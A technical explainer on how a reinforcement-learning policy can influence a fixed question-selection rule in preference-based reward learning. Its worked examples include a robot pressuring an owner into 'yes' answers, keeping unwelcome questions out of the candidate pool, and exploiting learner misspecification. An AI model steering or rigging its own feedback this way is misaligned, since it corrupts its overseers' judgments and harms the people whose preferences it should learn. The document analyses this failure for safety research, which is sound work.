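# How an agent can influence a fixed rule for choosing preference questions

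## How a fixed rule chooses questions for a reward learner

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine-learning system toward a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, needs a formula for the reward, a number that scores what the agent does. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, adapts to earn as much reward as possible. For many tasks, people can recognize the right behavior but can't write a formula to score it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

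The method replaces the formula with a person's judgments. The person watches two short clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the clips scores that agree with the person's picks, and the policy trains on those scores. Chatbot developers use the same procedure on pairs of written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call it a central framework for aligning language models with what people want.

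Zhou and Biyik (2026) note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that asking a person thousands of questions often doesn't scale. Many systems therefore score the possible questions with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful each answer would be, and ask the person the highest-scoring one. Engineers normally choose this formula before training starts, and the agent cannot edit it. But the agent may still influence the formula's inputs, and through them which questions people see and what reward the system learns.

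### From comparisons to beliefs about the reward

A choice between two clips tells the learner something only if the learner assumes some link between choices and rewards. This assumption is the answer model, or likelihood. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the total reward of clip A. The probability that the person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

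where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher reward. With $\beta = 1$, two clips of equal reward give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of the better clip, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to the reward of every clip changes no prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can reveal differences in reward and never its absolute level.

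The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap grows. But people misclick and lose attention at a fairly constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

With an answer model in hand, learning is an application of Bayes' rule. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, a robotics paper of 2019, describe the unknown reward by a list of weights $\omega$ on features such as speed or distance from obstacles. The learner starts with a prior over $\omega$. After an answer $y$ to a question $q$ it multiplies the probability of each candidate $\omega$ by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

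$$P(\omega \mid q, y) \propto P(y \mid q, \omega)\, P(\omega)$$

The posterior is the learner's beliefs about the reward after the answers so far, and it serves as the prior for the next question.

### Scoring a question by expected information gain

The best-known acquisition function is expected information gain: the uncertainty about the reward before the question, minus the uncertainty that the learner expects to have left after hearing the answer. Entropy measures the uncertainty. For a single yes/no matter that the learner believes with probability $p$, it is

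$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose a learner is unsure whether a user cares more about speed than about avoiding obstacles, and the user answers without error. If the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to speed mattering more, the entropy is 1 bit before the answer and 0 after it, so the question yields 1 bit of information. If the probability is already 0.9, the question yields only 0.469 bits, because the answer would usually confirm what the learner already believed.

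Errors in the user's answers lower these values. If the user answers wrongly one time in ten and the learner's belief is again 0.9, the learner expects a "yes" with probability 0.82, which would raise the belief to about 0.988, and a "no" with probability 0.18, which would lower it to 0.5. The expected entropy after the answer is about 0.258 bits, and the gain is about 0.211 bits. The probability-weighted average of the two possible later beliefs is exactly 0.9, the same as the starting belief. This equality always holds for a Bayesian learner judging by its own model, and it partly explains why engineers like the rule.

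Expected information gain also equals the entropy of the learner's prediction of the answer, minus the average entropy the answer would have if the learner knew the reward. This form is easier to compute, and Bıyık and colleagues use it to separate two reasons why an answer can be hard to predict. The learner may not know the person's reward, or the person may be close to indifferent and could give any answer. The subtraction removes the uncertainty due to indifference, so expected information gain measures only the uncertainty due to not knowing the reward.

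Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 meters per second. Volume removal, an older rule, splits the range in half and chooses a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1, which no user can tell apart. They prove that a question made of identical clips gets the maximum score under volume removal. The same question gets the minimum score under expected information gain.

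Researchers still choose questions by expected information gain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies it to a robot that shows a person two trajectories. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies it to clinicians who compare patient outcomes, but considers information about one particular quantity rather than the whole reward.

This calculation is difficult for large neural networks. A standard reward model outputs a single score without a measure of its uncertainty, a gap that *RewardUQ* (2026) aims to fill, and an exact posterior over millions of weights is infeasible to compute. Engineers usually use ensemble disagreement instead. They train several reward models on slightly different samples of the answers and treat the spread of the models' predictions as the uncertainty. Suppose three models give clip A a 90%, 50%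 and 10% chance of winning against clip B. A person's answer would show which model is closer. If all three predict 50%, the average is the same but the spread is zero, so the pair gets the lowest possible score. Zhou and Biyik call disagreement the most common rule of this kind.

### The learning loop

The template for most later systems comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. Three processes run side by side, none waiting for the others to finish:

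1. The policy acts in its environment and produces a stream of behavior, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the currently predicted reward.
2. A selection step cuts pairs of clips out of that stream, each clip one to two seconds long, and sends some of them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons that people have made so far, and its updated weights go back to the first process.

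The person can prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. If they decline, the pair is left out of the data. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. On most of the simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human answers came close to matching reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in under an hour.

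The reward model is an ensemble of three predictors. Each trains on a different sample drawn with replacement from the database of answers, so their training data overlap but differ. To choose questions, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show. Each predictor forecasts the winner of every pair, and the system shows the person the pairs with the highest variance among the three forecasts. The same ensemble also provides the reward on which the policy trains, which is the predictors' average after some rescaling.

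Christiano and colleagues call this selection rule a "crude approximation" and report that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ideally, they would have scored each question by the expected value of its answer. They were more committed to asking questions throughout training, because a reward model that learned only from questions gathered at the start performed poorly. The rate at which people answer questions falls during training, roughly halving each time the number of training steps doubles.

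Later work has changed the rule far more than the loop. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for near-ties. Their learner estimates the difference in reward between every pair of responses, with a confidence interval around each estimate. A pair's score is the half-width of its interval minus the absolute value of the estimate. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 1.9, give or take 2, and another has a difference of 0.2, give or take 1. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the first pair, because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the pairs 0.1 and 0.8 and chooses the second, because it is much less clear which response is better.

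This is in slight tension with the advice of Bıyık and colleagues, who consider a pair a poor question if the person struggles to choose between the two options. Zhao and Jun want the right winner for every pair in a given set, while Bıyık and colleagues want the weights behind the choices, so the two rules can choose different pairs for the same person. Under both rules, the learner scores the candidate pairs, asks, refits and scores again.

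### What the formula leaves open

All these systems fit one line of notation:

$$q_t = \arg\max_{q \in C_t} \; a(q;\ \text{posterior}_t,\ \text{encoder}_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the question the person sees at round $t$, $C_t$ is the candidate pool (the questions the rule may score then), and $a$ is the acquisition function. The posterior may be a proper probability distribution or an ensemble of three predictors. The encoder is the part of a network that turns a raw clip or text into a list of features that later parts use.

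The encoder belongs in the formula because the learner's uncertainty is always about features. In a common design for language models, which Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of a few thousand features that a pretrained network extracts from the prompt and the response. If the encoder gives two responses identical features, every possible set of weights predicts a tie. Disagreement and information gain are then both zero, however different the responses look to a person.

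The function $a$ has no subscript $t$ because engineers fix it. They do so because a policy trained toward high learned reward could choose questions whose answers make high reward easier to get. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor earns 1 by the doctor's. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier standard by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

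An agent can also choose whom to ask merely for convenience. In the blog post *reward function learning the learning process*, a robot must find out whether to cook or wash, and it can ask either an adult or an infant, who answers at random. If either person's answer would settle which task to do, the robot's best policy is to ask the infant, who is nearer.

An agent that picks its own questions doesn't necessarily misbehave. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the reward it expects from acting at once with the reward it expects after asking a question, minus a penalty for asking. This is sensible if the answer reveals a goal the user already has. But if the answer partly creates the goal and the agent can predict the answer, the comparison favors questions that lead to easier goals.

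Expected information gain scores how much uncertainty an answer should remove, regardless of which reward comes out ahead. Under the learner's own model, no question shifts its beliefs in a predictable direction, as the example with a belief of 0.9 showed. But this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learner's posterior and answer model. A policy that has adapted to a regularity in people's answers that the learner's model lacks can predict better than the learner how a question will shift the learner's beliefs.

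Fixing $a$ therefore determines how the system scores a question but not the other three arguments. The policy can influence the candidate pool because the candidates are usually clips of its own behavior, and a behavior it never shows cannot appear in a question. The same applies to language models when developers build the comparisons from the trained model's own outputs. *How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Is Exploited to Optimize Misaligned Biases* treats this as a vulnerability. The policy can also influence the posterior because the posterior depends on people's answers about what the policy did, and the policy's behavior can affect their judgment.

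The agent can influence the encoder whenever the encoder shares weights with the policy or keeps learning from the policy's data, since each update then changes which clips the rule counts as similar. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the pretrained network frozen and updates only small reward heads on top of it, mainly to save computation, but Liu and colleagues report that developers often train the whole reward model end to end, including the encoder.

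## When a change in the questions changes the reward that is learned

A policy can influence the questions without pushing the learned reward in any particular direction. Suppose a household robot spends all its time in the kitchen. Its owner will answer many questions about kitchens and none about gardens, so the system will learn a lot about what the owner wants in the kitchen and little about what they want in the garden. The answers about the kitchen still depend on what the owner wants. If the robot could get the owner to say "yes" regardless of what they want, it would be pushing the learned reward toward a particular conclusion.

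For example, suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the owner wants the robot to rearrange the kitchen shelves. Rearranging them is worth 10 if the claim is true and -8 if it is false, while leaving them alone is worth 0. If nobody asks the owner, rearranging has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 8 = 1, so the robot rearranges. If the system asks and the owner answers correctly, the robot rearranges only after a "yes", and the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

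Now suppose the robot can run a vacuum cleaner beside the owner while the question comes up. An owner who wants the shelves rearranged still says "yes", but one who doesn't also says "yes" 60% of the time, to make the robot go away. The learner's answer model allows for no errors by people, so the learner takes any "yes" as proof of A. The probability of a "yes" is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the learner's expected belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

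The robot now expects a learned reward of 0.8 × 10 = 8, but the owner's true expected value is only 2.6. In half of all cases the owner wanted the change and gains 10, and in another 30% the owner said "yes" without wanting it and loses 8. A policy trained on the learned reward therefore scores higher with the vacuum on (8 rather than 5), even though this lowers the owner's true expected value from 5 to 2.6.

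Keeping the acquisition function fixed doesn't help here. Under an answer model without errors, the question about A yields 1 bit of expected information whether or not the vacuum is running, so the rule scores the two situations equally.

### Why a correct learner's average belief stays the same

If the learner's answer model is correct, no choice of question can move its expected belief. Before asking question $q$, the learner predicts each answer $y$ with probability $P(y \mid q)$, which it gets by averaging $P(y \mid q, \omega)$ over its current beliefs about the reward weights $\omega$. To find the expected posterior, weight each possible posterior by the probability of the answer that leads to it:

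$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,P(\omega \mid q, y) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\frac{P(y \mid q, \omega)\,P(\omega)}{P(y \mid q)} = P(\omega)\sum_y P(y \mid q, \omega) = P(\omega)$$

The last step uses only the fact that the probabilities of the possible answers add up to 1, so it holds whether $q$ was selected by the acquisition function, by the policy or at random. The same argument applies after each answer, starting from the new posterior, so a plan for asking a hundred questions can't change the average either.

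A single answer can change the learner's belief a lot, such as from 0.5 to 1 in favor of A when A is true and the answer is correct. The equality applies to the average over everything the learner considers possible, weighted by the learner's own probabilities.

It also requires the answers to arrive as often as the learner predicts. The two copies of $P(y \mid q)$ cancel because one is the frequency of the answer and the other is the learner's prediction of that frequency. If the answers really arrive with probability $P^*(y \mid q)$, the expected posterior is

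$$P(\omega)\sum_y \frac{P^*(y \mid q)}{P(y \mid q)}\,P(y \mid q, \omega)$$

With the vacuum on, the learner predicts a "yes" with probability 0.5 but gets one with probability 0.8, which is 1.6 times the predicted probability. In the learner's model, an owner for whom A is true always says "yes", so the expected belief in A is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

If the learner knows the error rate, a "yes" beside the vacuum raises its belief that A is true only to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. A "no" still proves that A is false, so the expected belief is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, as the derivation requires. After a "yes", rearranging is worth 0.625 × 10 - 0.375 × 8 = 3.25. Asking beside the vacuum is therefore worth 0.8 × 3.25 = 2.6 by the learned reward, which is also its true value. The policy now does better by turning the vacuum off first. The acquisition function also ranks the quiet question higher, because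 the question beside the vacuum yields only about 0.24 bits.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a general definition. They describe a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history $h$, meaning everything the agent did and observed. Averaging the reward functions with those probabilities gives an expected reward function $e_\rho(h)$. The agent also has beliefs $\xi$ about which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the sum

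$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

comes out the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any partial history $h_m$. Otherwise it is riggable. The learner that trusts every "yes" is riggable. Averaged over the possible answers, its learned reward for rearranging the shelves is 1 if the robot lets the question come up quietly, and 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 if the vacuum is on.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It requires some rule $\eta$ that determines the correct reward from the environment $\mu$ alone, so that the learner's uncertainty about the reward is only uncertainty about the environment:

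$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The agent's actions can then affect which facts it discovers, but not what those facts imply about the reward. A Bayesian learner with a correct model works this way as long as the owner's wish is a fact the robot cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, by the same averaging argument as before.

Whether a process has these properties depends on what the agent believes. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. They keep the child's rule of adopting whichever career a parent names, and change only what the child believes about the parents.

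Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because there is a fact about which career is right and asking either parent reveals it.

If the child instead thinks that all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives even odds of each career. But it is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child becomes certain of banking after asking the mother, or of medicine after asking the father, so a rule $\eta$ would have to make both rewards correct in the same case, which is impossible.

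The process becomes riggable once the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", because the child can then choose the reward by choosing which parent to ask.

The middle case can also occur in the shelves example. Suppose that an owner beside the vacuum says "yes" or "no" at random, and the learner still assumes there are no errors. A "yes" comes half the time, as the learner predicts, so the expected belief stays at 0.5 and the expected value under the learned reward is still 5. The true value is only 0.5, because the robot rearranges half the time regardless of what the owner wants. Both ways of asking have the same value under the learned reward, so even a tiny penalty for waiting for quiet would lead the robot to ask beside the vacuum, where the answer is uninformative.

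Armstrong and colleagues' chess example is more extreme. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white, with a reward if white wins, or black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward has a probability of 1/2 whatever the agent does, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, an agent playing white is rewarded if black wins, so it can earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. The swap changes only which reward goes with which side, so the average of the two reward functions stays the same.

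Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward, and therefore the same best behavior. For the child with four equally likely combinations, their construction makes the correct reward the average of the two careers' rewards if the parents disagree. If both say "banker", the correct reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The agent behaves as if it were discovering a fixed reward, but nobody would have chosen that reward as the child's real interest.

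### What an agent gives up to rig its reward

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child again knows both answers in advance, and asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either career's reward. The child still asks her, because it then scores 10 - 1 = 9 under the banker reward, while asking the father would score 1 under the doctor reward. But if either reward is held fixed, asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother.

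Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that one can always replace the reward functions of a riggable process with others, keeping the structure of the learning the same, so that the best policy does make the sacrifice. A riggable process therefore doesn't always produce this behavior with its actual rewards.

They also trained agents in a small grid world. An agent asks a parent by walking onto that parent's square. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The banker's reward gives 10 for money, the doctor's gives 1 for a stethoscope, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two rewards. The designers count the mother's answer as correct. They compare the standard agent with an agent made uninfluenceable by setting its reward to whatever the mother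 would say if it asked her.

| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | True reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
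| The parents agree, with equal odds on each career | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward doesn't become the banker's until she has said it, so it wastes four turns walking over to hear the answer. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because it knows that either answer would leave it with the less generous reward. By its own count, it earns half of the 10 for the money, minus 0.1 for the turn, although the money is worth nothing under the doctor's reward.

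The third row shows the loss from influence without rigging. The agent asks the father because he is nearer. If the parents agree, it averages 5.2, and if they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and gets -0.3, so the true average is 2.45.

These experiments show what the best policy looks like once an agent has found it. The policies in the third row took a long time to learn, even though the grid is tiny and the agents practiced in it many times. The results therefore don't show how often a large system would find such a strategy during ordinary training.

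### When the learner can ignore where the pool came from

In the second row of the table, the agent benefits from knowing something about the answers that the learner hasn't taken into account. The household robot can do this even when the answers are honest. Suppose it overheard the owner on the phone and knows whether A is true, but the call isn't in the learner's records. The robot then behaves so that the question about A enters the candidate pool only if A is true.

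If A is true, the system asks, the owner says "yes", and the belief rises to 1. If A is false, the system doesn't ask, the belief stays at 0.5, and the robot rearranges the shelves anyway. The expected belief is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. By the learned reward, this strategy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is more than the 5 from always asking. Its true value is 1, the same as never asking, because the robot rearranges the shelves in every case. The learner's model of the answers is correct, but the learner fails to treat the absence of a question as evidence that A is false.

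Writing out the full likelihood shows where the mistake enters. Let $D_{t-1}$ be everything the learner has recorded before round $t$, including the earlier pools. The probability of the whole record, if the true reward weights are $\omega$, is

$$P(D_T \mid \omega) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(C_t \mid D_{t-1}, \omega)\; P(q_t \mid C_t, D_{t-1})\; P(y_t \mid q_t, C_t, D_{t-1}, \omega)$$

The likelihood of each round is the product of the probability that its pool of questions arose, the probability that the rule picked this question from the pool, and the probability of the answer. A fixed acquisition function uses only the pool and the record, so the probability of its choice doesn't depend on the candidate reward $\omega$. That probability multiplies the likelihood of every candidate reward by the same number, so it cancels when the learner normalizes its posterior.

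The pool's factor cancels only if $P(C_t \mid D_{t-1}, \omega)$ is the same for every $\omega$, which means that the pool gives no information about the reward beyond what is in the learner's records. The robot that overheard the phone call breaks this condition. A learner that included the factor would conclude from the missing question that A is false, and its expected belief would return to 0.5. Most learners also simplify the answer's factor to $P(y_t \mid q_t, \omega)$, which is correct only if nothing else in the situation, such as a vacuum cleaner, affects the answer.

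In statistics, this is a missing-data problem, because each unasked question leaves an answer missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that made the data missing. The data must be "missing at random", meaning that the chance of this pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the missing values, given the observed data. The parameters of that process must also be distinct from the quantity of interest, so that learning about one gives no information about the other. Rubin calls these the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. The eavesdropping robot violates the first condition, because the answer is missing exactly when it would have been "no".

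A policy can strongly influence the pool without violating either condition. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the policy depends on earlier answers, which the learner has on record, and on a physics simulator, which contains no information about what the contractors want. So although the pool is full of the policy's own behavior, it should carry no extra information about the reward. A chatbot or a household robot also observes the people whose preferences the system is learning, so its behavior could reflect facts about them that the learner never recorded.

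Even in the simulator, a learner can lose evidence by dropping the pairs that people decline to compare. If people tend to decline when two clips seem equally good, each refusal is evidence that the clips differ little in reward.

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, asks whether a learner's choice of data can bias its conclusions, and answers that a Bayesian learner doesn't need to undo the effects of how it collected the data. This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect our conclusions only through how probable they were under each hypothesis. The argument is sound for the acquisition function, because the rule's choice contributes the same factor to the likelihood under every hypothesis. It would apply to the pool only under the condition above.

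*Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) discusses a puzzle that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994. If a researcher looks at the data before deciding what to estimate, classical statistics requires a correction for the selection, but Bayesian statistics doesn't. They differ because a classical statistician asks how well a method works over many repetitions with one fixed truth, while a Bayesian averages over the possible truths, weighted by the prior. The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on how good the prior is.

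The learner's prior matters a great deal if the policy has more experience than the learner. Suppose only 5% of owners want their shelves rearranged, and the policy has adapted to this over many households, while the learner still starts at 0.5 with each new owner. Asking is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 under the learned reward and not asking is worth 1, so the policy gets more learned reward if the question never comes up. The true value of not asking is 0.05 × 10 - 0.95 × 8 = -7.1. This happens even though the answers are honest, the answer model is correct, and the robot has no extra information about this owner.

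One remedy is to model how the questions are chosen. KIPAC's *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, a set of course notes on astronomical data, gives the rule that a model must account for everything that determines the data. Astronomers must decide whether they can ignore the gaps in a survey, and model them if they can't.

*The Poincaré Problem* models a baker who gives a suspicious customer the heaviest of several loaves, so the customer's loaves misrepresent what the bakery produces. From a year of simulated data, the analysis recovers both the true distribution of weights and the number of loaves the baker chose from, which was four. But the estimates are quite uncertain and depend on strong assumptions about how the baker chooses. Correcting for selection would be harder for a reward learner, because training keeps changing the policy that shapes the pool.

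### When the reward model cannot represent the truth

MacKay's argument also assumes that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. He writes that this assumption may prove to be the "main weakness" of his criteria for choosing data. If the assumption is false, the mixture of questions can change the learned reward even if every answer is honest and the learner records every pool.

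Suppose the owner likes the robot to move fast in the kitchen and slowly in the garden, but the reward model has only one weight for speed. Each question compares a fast clip with a slow clip from the same place, the fast clip scores one unit higher on speed, and the owner never makes a mistake. If 90% of the questions come from the kitchen, the fast clip wins 90% of the time, and the best-fitting weight under the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If the robot spends so much time in the garden that only 20% of the questions come from the kitchen, the best-fitting weight is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$, so the model favors slow movement everywhere.

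The robot has reversed the learned reward by choosing where to spend its time. Adding a second weight, for how much speed matters in the garden, would solve the problem because each set of answers would then affect only its own weight. The mix of questions would change only how quickly the learner becomes sure of each weight.

Errors of this kind are common. Cohn, who worked on query selection in the 1990s, observes that most methods for choosing queries assume an approximately unbiased learner, although such learners exist for very few problems. Bias often causes a large part of a learner's error, and it causes all of the error when the learner is deterministic and the data contain no noise. Reducing uncertainty doesn't remove this error. The learner with one weight for speed becomes more certain as the answers come in but remains wrong about one of the two places.

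Large neural networks can represent far more than one weight for speed, but engineers usually train them by minimizing the average error on the data they have. This assumes the data is a representative sample of the cases that matter, while active learning is designed to select an unrepresentative one. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to remove the resulting bias with small changes to existing methods. Removing it typically improves the estimate of the average error but doesn't always improve the model. The bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression, but it can help neural networks with more parameters than data generalize.

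*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates this statistical bias from overfitting bias. Statistical bias comes from the unrepresentative sample and is present whatever the network's weights are. Overfitting bias arises because the network is judged on the same data it was trained on, and it remains even if the sample is representative. Correcting for selection therefore can't be expected to close the gap between training error and test error, and mildly oversampling unusual cases may partly offset overfitting.

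The finding that the bias can be harmless is reassuring for ordinary active learning, where the rule picks unusual questions and nothing in the system benefits from errors in a particular direction. It doesn't carry over to a pool shaped by a policy that trains on the learned reward, because that policy benefits from errors in its favor.

### Steering without rigging

Steering the questions becomes rigging if the robot's choices change the average reward that the system learns. For that, some behavior must make the records differ, on average, from what the learner predicts. This can happen if the learner is wrong about the answers, the prior or the origin of the pool, or if its reward model is too simple. Such a mistake does not always change the average. Suppose owners answer at random half the time whatever the robot does. The learner will be overconfident, but if its belief in A starts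 at 0.5, its average belief stays at 0.5. The policy also has to find the behavior that exploits the mistake, which depends on how training works.

A learner that nobody can rig is still worse off if the robot steers its questions and the number of questions is limited. Suppose the learner has a correct model and one question left. It is unsure about claim A and about claim B, that the owner wants the porch light left on. Leaving the light on is worth 1 if B is true and -1 if it is false, and switching it off is worth 0. Each claim has a probability of 0.5, so a question about either one yields 1 bit, and expected information gain ranks the two questions equally.

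Asking about A gives an expected value of 5, all from the shelves. Asking about B gives 0.5 from the light and 1 from rearranging the shelves without asking about A, for a total of 1.5. If the robot's behavior keeps A out of the pool, the owner loses 3.5 in expected value. The learner's beliefs remain accurate on average, and the learned reward correctly predicts 1.5, so comparing predicted reward with actual reward would not reveal this loss.

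Asking questions in poor conditions also wastes part of the budget. Even if the learner knows how often people say "yes" beside a vacuum cleaner, it needs five independent "yes" answers in a row to become 93% sure of A, while one answer in a quiet room would settle it. A larger budget makes up for both kinds of waste, but only if the robot's behavior puts the question about A into the pool at some point.

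## Visited states decide which questions can be asked

A household robot that never enters the garden generates no questions about it, because the candidate pool usually contains only clips of the robot's own behavior. How quickly the pool reflects a change in the policy depends on how the system stores those clips.

### From the policy to the candidate pool

In the loop that Christiano and colleagues built, pairs of clips come straight from the stream of behavior that the current policy is producing. Many newer robotics systems use off-policy learning instead. They store old behavior and keep training on it, which greatly reduces how much the policy has to practice. PEBBLE, a system from 2021 on which many later ones build, works this way. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe its standard implementation, in which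 the path from the policy to the question has four steps:

1. The policy acts in its environment. Its choices determine its visitation distribution, meaning how often it reaches each state and action.
2. The system stores each episode. One buffer of episodes serves to train the policy, and a second buffer holds copies of the most recent episodes for choosing questions. When a new episode arrives and the second buffer is full, the oldest one drops out.
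3. Every 5,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the task, the system draws a large batch of random pairs of clips from the second buffer. This batch is the candidate pool.
4. The acquisition function scores the pairs, and the person sees the pairs with the highest scores.

Write $d^{\pi}(\sigma)$ for how often a policy $\pi$ produces the clip $\sigma$. If the second buffer holds the last $N$ episodes, and the policies $\pi_{t-N+1}, \dots, \pi_t$ produced them, then a random clip in the pool is $\sigma$ with probability

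$$\mu_t(\sigma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=t-N+1}^{t} d^{\pi_i}(\sigma)$$

With $N = 1$, the pool contains only clips of the current policy. With $N = 100$, 1% of the clips come from the latest episode and the rest come from earlier versions of the policy.

Each question compares two clips, so a question comparing two examples of a rare behavior is much rarer than the behavior itself. Suppose 1% of the stored clips come from the garden and the pool contains 100 random pairs. The chance that at least one pair includes a garden clip is 87%, but the chance that at least one pair compares two garden clips is only 1%. The owner can tell the robot how to move in the garden only by comparing two garden clips. If the robot cuts its garden visits tenfold, so that 0.1% of clips come from there, the first chance falls to 18% and the second falls about a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

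### Removing one clip changes the question

The question can change while the rule stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the pool contains every possible pair from four clips of the household robot, and the reward model is an ensemble of three. The models predict total rewards of 2, 0 and -2 for throwing out old food, and 0, 2 and 0 for washing a vase. All three predict 1 for mopping and 0 for sweeping. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ turns each model's rewards into a chance that one clip is preferred to the other. The pair's score is the standard deviation of the three chances.

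| Pair | Chance that the first clip wins, by model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Food against vase | 88%, 12%, 12% | 0.36 |
| Food against sweeping | 88%, 50%, 12% | 0.31 |
| Food against mopping | 73%, 27%, 5% | 0.28 |
| Vase against mopping | 27%, 73%, 27% | 0.22 |
| Vase against sweeping | 50%, 88%, 50% | 0.18 |
| Sweeping against mopping | 27%, 27%, 27% | 0 |

The system asks the owner to compare the food with the vase. If the food clip is missing, the three highest-scoring pairs disappear, and the same formula selects the vase and mopping for comparison. If the owner prefers mopping, the answer favors models 1 and 3 equally, and those two models still differ completely on the food.

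This can happen without anyone deleting the clip. The policy trains on the average of the three predictions, which is 0 for the food, 0.67 for the vase and 1 for mopping, so a policy that maximizes this average will mop. Once the stored episodes contain only mopping, every pair in the pool scores zero, even though the models disagree about the food as much as before. If the owner's true reward for throwing out the food is 2, the robot gives up a reward of 1 each time it mops instead, and no question in the pool can reveal this.

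### Why informative questions often help the policy little

The danger so far has been a pool that follows the policy too closely, but Hu and colleagues studied questions that follow it too loosely. They wanted to explain why elaborate rules for finding informative questions had barely done better than random choice in several comparisons. They argue that these rules often pick clips of things the policy no longer does, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. An answer about such a clip may improve the reward model overall while doing little for what the policy is learning now.

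They first demonstrate it in a simple navigation task. An agent starts at (1, 1) on a plane and must reach (10, 10) as fast as possible, moving at most 1 unit in each coordinate per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A program that knows this reward answers the questions in place of a person. The whole training run is limited to eight questions, each comparing two clips of five steps.

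Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with three ways of selecting questions. Uniform selection picks stored clips at random, disagreement selection applies the usual ensemble rule, and policy-aligned selection picks from the clips the policy has just produced. The first question was random with all three, because the reward models had no answers to learn from yet.

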